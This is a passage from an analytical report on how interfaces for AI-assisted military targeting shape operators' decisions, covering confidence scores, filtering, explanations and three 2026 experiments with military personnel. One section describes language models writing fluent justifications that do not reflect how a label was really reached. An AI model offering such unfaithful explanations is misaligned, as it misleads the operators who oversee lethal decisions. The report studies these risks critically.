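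The researchers' design decision is sounder than their statistics. They used level 7 automation to find the missiles that could reach the new target, because fuel and warhead type follow fixed rules and no one could search 128 missiles by hand in time. They left the ranking out of the next prototype because the "best" missile may depend on information the algorithm doesn't have, such as a forecast that another target will appear soon.

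Later work supports the worry about wrong advice but complicates the remedy. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had 90 online volunteers decide whether to land a simulated Mars probe with advice from a computer that was right 60% of the time. Everyone recorded a judgment before seeing the advice and could then change it. Volunteers who had first seen the weather, satellite positions and entry angle were less likely to end up agreeing with wrong advice, though on average they still agreed with it about 40% of the time. Because the computer failed in particular weather conditions, the weather display helped those volunteers recognize wrong advice, so the experiment is stronger evidence for showing operators the right information than for showing it in any particular order.

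Cummings's later writing also warns against assuming that more human involvement is always safer. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that requiring a person to watch a weapon until impact, ready to abort, often gives them a task at which they are likely to make deadly errors. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Pentagon's Maven system has an algorithm that can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. The Tomahawk prototype left this feature out.

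### The moral buffer

In a 2006 paper on how interfaces affect operators' sense of responsibility, Cummings argues that a weapon interface can become a "moral buffer", a layer of psychological distance that lets people feel detached from the harm they cause.

Part of Cummings's argument concerns physical distance. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an authority told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", who was secretly working with the experimenters. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% did when they could not. A person redirecting a missile from 1,000 miles away is in a position similar to that of the participants who could not see the learner.

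An interface can also affect who seems to be deciding. People readily treat computers as agents, and in a study Cummings cites, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. An operator who sees a ranked list may feel that the software chose the target and that pressing Accept only passed the choice along. Small design details could add to this detachment. Cummings gives the example of a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

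Cummings's idea that an interface can act as a moral buffer is plausible, but none of the studies she cites tested a weapon screen with and without the buffer. The missile creates distance as much as the interface does, and a screen can reduce that distance, as when a drone image shows an analyst a driver whom an artillery crew would never have seen. Cummings has better evidence for accountability as a partial remedy. In a flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. This supports the link between accountability and checking, whether or not operators feel morally distant.

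### The "single pane of glass"

Targeting software now tends to put everything on one screen. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper used the phrase "single pane of glass" in 2023 for a capability of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with unmanned vessels and AI. Naval News' *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet’s Unmanned Vision* reports that AI helps one person control several unmanned systems at once and manage the information they send back.

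Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, examined that promise in *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, for which she interviewed American and Dutch practitioners. Using Task Force 59 as her example, she finds that the single screen relies on many private companies' systems, each feeding the next, which makes it very hard to trace why something appeared. Klonowska concludes that dashboards shape how people think as well as what they see, because they determine in advance "what merits attention and is acted upon".

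On the example screen, the yellow box around the lorry might depend on one company's drone, a second company's detection model and a third company's map. If the map supplier's software drops a vehicle because its coordinates look faulty, the analyst sees an empty road and has no obvious person to ask.

Frequent updates make the layers even harder to follow. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska warns that armed forces usually cannot test each new version adequately. Task Force 59 was proud of making software changes within hours during an exercise. Klonowska's interviews and case study show how a dashboard can direct attention, but not how often a commander would have decided differently with a different dashboard.

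### The triage trap

The triage trap described earlier is the most extreme form of filtering. In Talbert's example, aircraft are low on fuel, the software highlights one building, and the commander can only approve it or not. Talbert contrasts this with the Patriot shootdowns, where the crews could see contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. Training operators to be sceptical might have helped the Patriot crews, but a commander who doubts the highlighted building still can't see the alternatives the software left out.

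The difference affects how an armed force should test its operators. A natural measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. An analyst could have a perfect catch rate while the four launchers below the cut-off drive away, because the software never recommended them.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the other team. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the software moved that camera's feed down the list and promoted better matches elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, not as proof, and in the software's favour, the analyst could still open the feed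 after it dropped in the ranking.

Staff officers gave commanders short lists long before AI, and Talbert accepts that the institutional pressures are old. But a commander can ask a staff officer what was left off the list and why. A commander could learn the same from software only if its developers kept the discarded options and built a way to see them. Talbert also accepts that machine speed is sometimes necessary, as in missile defence, and is most concerned about deliberate strikes, where commanders have time to weigh alternatives.

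### A short list that learns from soldiers

In *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), Kase, Hung and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and partner institutions propose software for what they call "AI-directed decisional guidance" in wargames and mission planning, where staff compare possible courses of action. The software would narrow the options to a short list of optimal and near-optimal strategies, with a decision tree showing the estimated risks and rewards of each. It would learn from soldiers' choices and could track their gaze to find places and unlabelled targets that interest them.

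Gaze tracking could help with the problem filtering creates. If several experienced analysts keep looking at an unmarked vehicle beside a barn, the software could mark it on that basis, without any of them having to file a report.

The software could reinforce its own rankings. Suppose two plans are equally good, and soldiers pick whichever is listed first 65% of the time. Software that treats choices as evidence of quality would rate the first plan higher and keep it at the top, where soldiers would go on choosing it. Gaze data would be biased in the same way, because people look at whatever is marked on the screen. Developers could correct for this by varying the order in exercises and recording what each soldier saw. The proposal doesn't report an experiment that would show how serious the effect is.

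Kase and colleagues also want the software to estimate what each user already understands, so it can present the most relevant information. The same records could support the hypernudging screen described earlier.

### Why selection may still help

Defenders of these systems reply, with good reason, that people cannot look at everything, so something has to select what they see. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says that before such tools, 97% of the time went on gathering data and 3% on analysing it. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Without a machine's filter, analysts therefore often see whichever feed happens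 to be in front of them.

Narrowing people's choices can also improve their decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI scored each burning tile, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and players could select only tiles that scored within a set distance, ε, of the best one. With ε at 0.2, a player could choose any tile that scored at least 0.8, apart from a small random adjustment. At ε = 1 every tile was open, and at ε = 0 essentially only the AI's top-scoring tile was. The researchers tried many values of ε to find the best one.

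Players given this short list did about 30% better than players on their own. They also beat the AI alone by more than 2%, although the AI was far better at the game than unaided people.

The reply would apply to targeting only if a military filter had some of the advantages that the game provided. Each game ended with a score, so the researchers could set ε by results. A targeting cell seldom gets results so quickly, and developers may tune the filter by speed or output instead. CSIS reports that an American corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That is a large gain in productivity, but the comparison doesn't measure how many good options the software hid or how many bad ones it showed.

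The game also carried less risk than war, because every tile a player could select was really on fire. A poor choice wasted effort but never burned down a healthy forest. In war, all nine boxes on the example screen could be mistakes, so "none of these" has to be an option and as easy to choose as the others. Enemies, unlike fires, can also use deception. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces, so a filter that worked last month may fail once an enemy learns its criteria.

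In the game, tiles that players could not select stayed on the screen, faded, so players could still see what the AI had ruled out. A targeting screen could easily do the same with the button suggested earlier for revealing hidden objects, and unlike the game, it could let the operator select those objects.

The reply also depends on how often the filter drops something important, which armed forces can measure. Analysts could search a random sample of unmarked imagery, along with objects that scored just below the cut-off, and count the launchers they find. Checking a few thousand images would take far less than 85 years.

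## Confidence scores, labels and explanations

The 87% beside "Rocket launcher" on the example screen is a confidence score, a number the model attaches to its output. An operator with 90 seconds to decide will probably rely on it heavily, because nothing else on the screen shows how likely the software is to be wrong.

### How a model produces a score

Many image classifiers first assign a raw score to each possible label, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a model has three labels and scores a vehicle 3.3 for "rocket launcher", 1.0 for "lorry" and 0.2 for "bus". Raising *e* to these powers gives 27.1, 2.7 and 1.2, and dividing each by their total gives 87%, 9% and 4%.

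This arithmetic does not guarantee that the label is right 87% of the time. A model is calibrated if each score matches the real success rate of the outputs that receive it. Developers can check this by running the model on labelled images that were not used in training, grouping outputs with similar scores and counting how many in each group are right. Of 200 outputs that score about 87%, roughly 174 should be correct. If only 130 are, the real rate is 65% and the model is overconfident.

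Developers can often correct this without retraining the model. One common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before converting them to percentages. Dividing by 2 turns the 87% in the example into 65%. The top label stays the same, so the model is no better at telling launchers from lorries, but its scores come closer to real probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If one object in 100 is a launcher, a program that gave every object a launcher score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find a launcher.

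### When conditions change

A calibration test shows how reliable a model's confidence scores are only for images like those in the test. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) write in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* that target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that a training dataset cannot fully capture. This could happen with the three-label model if every lorry in its training images had a canvas cover. A lorry with an open load of pipes would be unlike those lorries, but the model would still have to divide 100% among "rocket launcher", "lorry" and "bus", because it has no "none of these" option. It might give most of that to "rocket launcher".

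The operator can't see that this has happened. In *Military AI*, an opinion article that also uses the figure of 87%, Oktenli points out that the number is almost meaningless outside the situations in which developers validated the system. Yet it looks the same on the screen as it does within them, where it is meaningful.

A single percentage also hides the source of the uncertainty. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. Fog over the valley is a problem with the data, and the operator might wait for it to clear or ask for a radar image. If a vehicle is unfamiliar to the model, a clearer picture may only make the model more confident in the wrong label, so the operator would do better to ask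 someone who knows vehicles.

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Klonowska, the legal researcher who studied military dashboards, says that if a system identifies targets badly in the rain, for example, its users need to know that. She regards working out when AI fails as one of the biggest current challenges. Updates make this harder, because a new version of the model may give a confidence score of 87% to outputs that are right 75% of the time, even if the old version was well calibrated. Developers would therefore have to repeat the calibration test after each change.

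Some methods replace the single score with a list of possible labels. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes one called conformal prediction. Developers choose a measure of how badly a label fits an image, according to the model. They apply it to labelled images kept out of training and find the cut-off that would include the true label in, say, 95% of cases. For a new image, the software lists every label that meets the cut-off. The example screen might read "Rocket launcher or lorry", which would at least alert the operator to the second possibility. But the 95% is an average over many images, and it holds only if the new images resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. It may no longer hold if an enemy starts covering launchers with tarpaulins.

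### What "90%" leaves out

A correct figure can mislead an operator who misunderstands what it refers to. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers. It flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects are launchers, so a flag is correct about 15% of the time. The detector flags 90% of launchers and only 5% of other objects, but there are 99 times as many other objects as launchers, so it produces 495 false flags.

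Suppose the screen shows "Detector performance: 90%" beside each flagged object. This is true, because the detector finds 90% of launchers. But the operator wants to know what share of flagged objects are launchers, and will easily mistake 90% for that figure. An operator who does so will think a flag is six times as reliable as it is. The operator may end up just as misinformed as in the earlier example, where the developer displayed 87% for a score of 61%, although this developer has not lied.

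Other true figures can mislead in the same way. The detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could advertise it as 95% accurate, even though a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The operator needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which depends on how common launchers are in the region as well as on the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so 67% of its flags would be right. A better detector would also raise this share. In the original region, finding all 100 launchers instead of 90 would raise it only from 15% to 17%, but cutting the error rate on other objects from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

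Calibrated scores can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose half the images in the calibration test showed launchers, and a score of 87% meant an 87% chance of a launcher, or odds of about 6.7 to 1. In a region where only one object in 100 is a launcher, the odds are 99 times lower, so an object that looks just as much like a launcher has about a 6% chance of being one.

The detector is still useful because it narrows 10,000 objects to 585 and raises the chance that any one of them is a launcher from 1% to 15%. That chance is high enough to justify looking at the drone image, but it is a very poor reason to fire. A developer could display "about 15 in 100 flags like this are launchers" instead of "90%", but someone would first have to estimate how common launchers are, which is uncertain in a war and changes when the enemy moves.

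### Preset thresholds

Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, reports that militaries struggle to implement and interpret confidence scores, which often frustrate users. Militaries have experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that users reject the system less.

A confidence threshold could reduce rejection in two ways. It removes the weakest outputs, so operators see fewer obvious mistakes and have less reason to give up on the software. If the screen also replaces the scores with identical boxes, operators can't tell which of the remaining outputs are weak, because an object that scored 61% looks the same as one that scored 98%. The first effect may improve decisions, but the second makes operators more accepting without improving the advice.

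Hiding the scores also makes it harder to decide what to check. Suppose the nine boxes on the example screen have calibrated scores of 98, 95, 92, 87, 74, 68, 66, 63 and 61%. About two of the nine labels are probably wrong. An operator who has time to open three images and chooses those with the lowest scores will find 1.1 mistakes on average. If the scores are hidden and the operator picks three at random, the average falls to about 0.65.

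War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* discusses a group of people whom a model has rated 59% likely to be hostile. In 41 cases out of 100 such a group would not be hostile, but an operator may be tempted to treat anything well over 50% as certain and to reduce the score to hostile or not hostile. A display threshold makes the same reduction before the operator sees anything. If the threshold is 60%, the group disappears from the map, as would an object that scored 2%. If it is 55%, the group gets the same box as an object that scored close to 100%.

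Defenders of thresholds can reply that an uncalibrated score that looks precise may do more harm than no score, and that a commander who sets a cut-off in a written order has at least taken responsibility for it. Both points are fair, but neither justifies hiding the scores that pass if those scores are reliable. Klonowska's account of the motive is another reason for caution. In the Asser Institute interview *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched* (2025), she says that states are working on "trust calibration" projects meant to minimise users' rejection of AI systems. Calibrated trust would include rejecting the system when it is wrong, so a project that only tries to reduce rejection is not calibrating trust.

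### Statistical confidence and legal doubt

Lawyers and engineers who work together can misunderstand each other because they use the word "confidence" differently. Klonowska told the Asser Institute that a lawyer who is confident about a target may be almost certain that attacking it is lawful. An engineer's confidence score is only a statistical estimate of what the object is, and lawyers may read it as more definite than it is.

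A classifier's score and the doubt that matters in law also rest on different evidence. The score depends on the sensor data the model receives. The legal doubt belongs to the person deciding, who has to consider everything they reasonably know, including reports the model never received. Suppose the model gives a vehicle 99% for "rocket launcher", and it is a launcher, but a message has just arrived that its crew is driving it to a collection point to surrender. The score is unchanged and still correct, but the legal doubt is now serious. Conversely, a launcher half hidden by trees might score only 55%, although the analyst has just watched it fire.

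The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage at which doubt begins. A developer who sets a threshold of 60% has therefore not translated the rule into software, even if the number seems cautious. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* concludes that without an understanding of the system in its context of use, confidence scores cannot reliably represent either the decision-maker's doubt or the lawfulness of the attack. A low score can still be a good reason for further checks, provided nobody skips them because a score is high.

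### Words, numbers and pictures

Each format for showing uncertainty has known problems. Marusich and colleagues report that people disagree about what "probably" and "possibly" mean in numbers. Percentages are more precise, but a screen full of them is hard to take in. Pictures such as shading or error bars can show many values at once, but both experts and beginners misread them. Marusich and colleagues doubt that a single best picture exists, since what works may depend on the task, the moment and the person. Practice with feedback helps. In one experiment they describe, people made choices using uncertain bus arrival times, learned the result each time, and improved over the session.

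Chen, Procci and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida note in their 2014 review, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but looks like a fivefold increase when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. On a targeting screen, that rise in accuracy would cut wrong identifications from one in 20 to one in 100.

They also recommend that military displays present outcomes as the chance of mission success rather than failure, because research suggests that people process information about losses less well and take greater risks to avoid them. But following this recommendation would itself steer operators. "80% chance of destroying the launcher" and "20% chance of missing it" contain the same information, so if operators fire more often after reading the first, the wording has changed their decisions without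 giving them a better reason to fire. The problem is worse for identification, because "87% rocket launcher" does not prompt an operator to consider that the object could be a lorry, as "13% chance that this is something else" might. Showing both figures would take little room and avoid favouring either.

Where a confidence score appears can matter as well as how it is worded. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compares two ways to show how sure target-recognition software is about what it has found. In one, a label beside each object gave the probabilities. In the other, users had to hover over a dot to see them. The researchers used a military simulator to move forces around a tactical map and paused it at decision points to test what users understood. Users understood the situation best with the label, which also ensured that they read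 all the relevant probabilities because none were hidden.

That fits the earlier point about effort. But the study had few participants and compared only two designs, and people who understand a probability may still act on it badly. Permanent labels would also clutter a map with 40 objects, where showing them on hover might work better.

Changing the format of advice can influence people even when neither format is clearer. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, had online participants play film executives deciding which films to produce. An AI advised them either in words (a film was "likely" to do well) or in numbers (a 75% probability). For some participants, the format changed between the practice round and the real one. Hood also rigged a test to make some participants feel like experts and others like novices. Participants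 earned five cents for each decision that matched majority opinion and lost five for each that didn't.

In the first experiment, with 103 participants, those who saw themselves as novices accepted more of the AI's recommendations after the format changed, although such a change might be expected to look like a fault and put people off. Hood calls the result significant but reports p = 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, in a second experiment with 157 participants, which added recommendations to cancel films. Hood suggests that the novices relied on the AI because they felt unable to do well on their own.

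If the effect is real, a redesigned screen could make inexperienced operators more compliant when they understand it least. The evidence for this is thin. The participants were members of the public judging film posters, and the "right" answer was the popular one, so the experiments can't show whether accepting more advice led to worse decisions.

### The Army's transparency model

A score gives an operator some idea of how far to believe a recommendation, but not why the software made it. The model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014 sets out what else a screen could show. They adapted it from a theory of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. Their version has three levels of information about the software itself:

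1. What it is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the likely outcome, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these predictions are.

On the example screen, the proposal to fire two guided rockets is first-level information. The screen gives no second-level reason, which could be "This battery is the only one in range with guided rockets." The estimate of "low" civilian harm is third-level information, though the screen doesn't show how uncertain it is. Chen and colleagues don't always call for all three levels. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

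They state that transparency should not always increase trust. If the extra information shows that the system is unreliable, a person who understands it ought to trust the system less. Designers can therefore test an explanation by measuring how it changes trust in a good system and in a bad one. If trust rises by the same amount in both, the explanation has not helped operators tell which one they are using.

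More information also gives operators more to read, and it doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment in which showing uncertainty through colours and symbols helped, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. In another study, a display marked the reliability of different kinds of information in green, yellow or red. Under high workload, performance fell less for people who had these markings than for people who used the same decision aid without them. A colour showing the reliability of a 40-minute-old vehicle position might help an operator more than a second decimal place on the confidence score.

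More recent work is moderately encouraging. Marusich and colleagues cite *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) as evidence that showing an AI's uncertainty visually alongside its predictions can improve people's accuracy and make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. But they think it may be too soon to say whether showing uncertainty is enough to make people rely on AI appropriately.

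### How explanations work on operators

An explanation can help an operator catch a mistake. If the software highlights the part of the image that led to the label "Rocket launcher", and that part is a stack of pipes, the operator has a specific reason to reject the label. Highlighting would also have made it easy to see that one classifier was telling wolves from dogs by the snow behind them.

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a recommendation simply because it comes with reasons. Few operators have time to check the reasons, and a system that gives them seems more competent than one that doesn't. An explanation that raised acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike would be no better than the large green Accept button, though design reviewers would be less likely to object to it.

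Researchers disagree about which result to aim for. Hood notes that explanations have increased people's reported trust in algorithms and their use of them, and treats any gain in use as desirable because algorithms generally improve decisions. That may be true on average, but operators in a targeting cell also need to reject recommendations that are wrong, and using algorithms more doesn't by itself make them better at that.

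Hood's second pair of experiments tested explanations on people with more relevant experience. In the first, 75 analysts who had experience with satellite imagery signed up to count four-door sedans in four blurry images, and 47 finished. Some saw only the AI's count. The rest saw a table of statistics for six algorithms, each with its own count, and had learned to pick the one that fitted the data best. Analysts with the table averaged 3.94 errors, compared with 6.06 for those without it (p = 0.03), but they did not follow the AI's advice more closely than the others did.

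The result is hard to interpret because the AI was fictitious. Hood generated its counts at random around the correct number, so the table could not have helped by revealing how a real algorithm reached its answer. Seeing six different counts may have helped instead. In the sample that Hood reproduces, they range from 4 to 26, a strong sign that no single count should be trusted without checking. If so, the result would support showing operators where several models disagree, which is much simpler than explaining how one of them works.

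In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted mistakes in passages of text. The fuller format again led to fewer errors, an average of 3.30 against 3.90 (p = 0.008). But the monograph prints the same two averages for participants' own estimates of how much they relied on the AI, so one pair is probably a misprint. Hood let half of the participants choose their format, and 68% of them picked the simpler one. Whichever format they chose, they performed about as well as the participants Hood had assigned to the fuller one.

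Hood concludes that letting people choose how a tool presents its advice may matter more than giving them more explanation. However, 89% of the participants with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of those without one. Because dropout was so uneven, and the people who stayed may have been unusually patient or able, any comparison of the two groups' accuracy is unreliable. The finishing rates are stronger evidence, and they suggest that analysts are much more willing to keep working with a tool when they have some control over how it presents its advice.

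### Fluent justifications

Demand for explanations will probably grow as military software moves from labelling vehicles to proposing plans. JED (2025), a magazine on electronic warfare, describes a programme called RELAX that is developing tailored explanations for military AI. Druce, who works on it, compares the problem to a move a Google DeepMind program made in the board game Go, which no expert understood but which proved critical to its victory. A military system might find an equally strange and effective tactic, but commanders would find it hard to trust without seeing the reasoning. Their hesitation would be justified, since a bad plan can look just as strange as a good one before it is carried out.

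Language models can now explain the reasoning in good prose. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that armed forces have been using AI to develop operational plans since language models arrived, so the same kind of software could write both a plan and the case for it. Hood lists four principles for explanations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A system should give evidence for its output, the user should be able to understand the explanation, the explanation should reflect how the system actually reached the output, and the system should advise only on situations it was designed for. A language model can easily write an explanation the user understands. Ensuring that the explanation reflects how the system reached its output is much harder, because a model can write a plausible justification for a label that another program assigned on an entirely different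 basis.

In the pipe lorry example, a language model asked to justify "Rocket launcher" could write that the vehicle carries long parallel tubes on a heavy chassis and has stopped near a known firing position. Asked to justify "Lorry", it could write that the vehicle carries long parallel pipes on a commercial chassis and has stopped near a building site. Both explanations might be accurate in every detail. An operator who sees only the first has a well-written argument for "Rocket launcher" and no sign that there was also an argument for "Lorry".

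A percentage shows some room for doubt, but a paragraph can sound equally sure whether the software's confidence is 61% or 98%. Language models do have advantages over a fixed display, since an operator can ask one what evidence counts against the label, or when the drone took the picture, and may get a useful answer in seconds. A developer could also have the software always present the best case for "Lorry" alongside the best case for "Rocket launcher". But reading two paragraphs of 60 words each takes about half a minute, which is as long as it takes to load the drone image and look at the vehicle.

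## Whether military personnel follow machine advice: three experiments

Almost none of the experiments described so far tested soldiers. Three studies published in 2026 did, in Israel, the United States and Australia. None of them found that military personnel simply do what a machine recommends, and the Israeli study found that they trusted the machine less than a human analyst. But the studies measured different things, and some of their published figures do not support their conclusions.

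### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

Legal scholars and ethicists often assume that people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human approval becomes a formality. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, tests this assumption in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

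The researchers asked participants to assess possible strikes and varied whether the intelligence appeared to come from an AI system or human analysts. Their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left the outcome open. Participants might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of concerns about the AI's limitations and who would answer for mistakes.

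Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from an AI system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information removed this difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study "with clear limitations".

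Shereshevsky's essay gives the direction of the gap but not its size, and in a sample this large even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose each experiment had 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, and each person judged one strike. If people approved about half the strikes, a gap of just over 6 percentage points would be significant. The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", but the aversion could be modest.

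A preference for human analysts doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose participants approve 70% of the strikes that analysts propose and 60% of those the AI proposes, but only half of the strikes in each group deserve approval. They trust the AI less than they trust the analysts, but they still approve too many of its strikes. Researchers would have to know which strikes the participants should have refused to detect this.

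### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task with right and wrong answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The paper compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

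Everyone began with five practice rounds and learned the right answer after each. Ten test rounds followed, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most test rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and a short description said it was either extensively tested and trained for the job or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

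Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, perhaps because they exclude rounds without advice or use some other counting method. By either measure, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from the algorithm (6.5% of rounds) as when it came from the analyst (6.1%). The description of testing mattered more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same under both descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

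A few words describing the adviser as well tested nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, although the advice in this experiment was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues see the increase as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested system is generally sensible. But on a real screen, the developer would probably write those words. Of everything the three studies measured, this result comes closest to showing that a developer could steer military personnel.

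The researchers counted mistakes in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

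Skill may explain part of that difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, where guessing would have scored 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model's adjustment for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes teaching on AI, probably contributed to the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

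The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably much too high. According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, including 516 for the cadets. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so cadets would have received advice in about 519 easier rounds. The 516 therefore seem to be nearly all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

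The paper counts 229 rejections among the cadets, but only about half of the 516 rounds, roughly 258, can have had correct advice. If all 229 were real, the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count may include cadets who kept an answer that the machine had just confirmed, which isn't a rejection of its advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

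### Shoot or hold fire in Australia

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested software that draws boxes around objects in a video and names them. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the colleagues and produced an object. The object was a rifle or camera in one set of clips and a gun or phone in the other. Cadets aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

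Participants had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the researchers counted it as correct to shoot an armed person and to hold fire on an unarmed one. The researchers added a correct label to some clips, an incorrect one to others, and none to the rest. They also varied the stranger's clothing in the first set and gender in the second.

In the first round, in August 2024, the labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for the cadets to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and repeated the experiment in September with 27 other cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

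| Label on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage (54 cadets) | Correct decisions, blurred footage (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for the rifle and camera clips, but they average out to its totals for all clips. Cadets watching blurred footage did best with incorrect labels, almost certainly by chance. Even so, when an incorrect label appeared on blurred footage, 45.2% of their answers described its effect on their decision as negative, compared with 34.2% for clear footage.

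### How large an effect 27 cadets could reveal

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power may find no significant effect only because it was too small.

In the blurred round, 27 cadets made 324 decisions, 108 for each type of label. They were 2.8 percentage points less accurate with correct labels than with incorrect ones, but the plausible range runs from about 15 points less accurate to 9 points more accurate. The calculation treats every decision as independent, which is a simplification because each cadet made 12.

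If correct labels produced 10 more correct decisions per 100 than incorrect ones, the effect would be important, because each decision is whether to shoot someone. The round with clear footage had about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the round with blurred footage had about a 37% chance. The researchers would have needed about 80 cadets watching blurred footage to raise that chance to 80%, the usual target.

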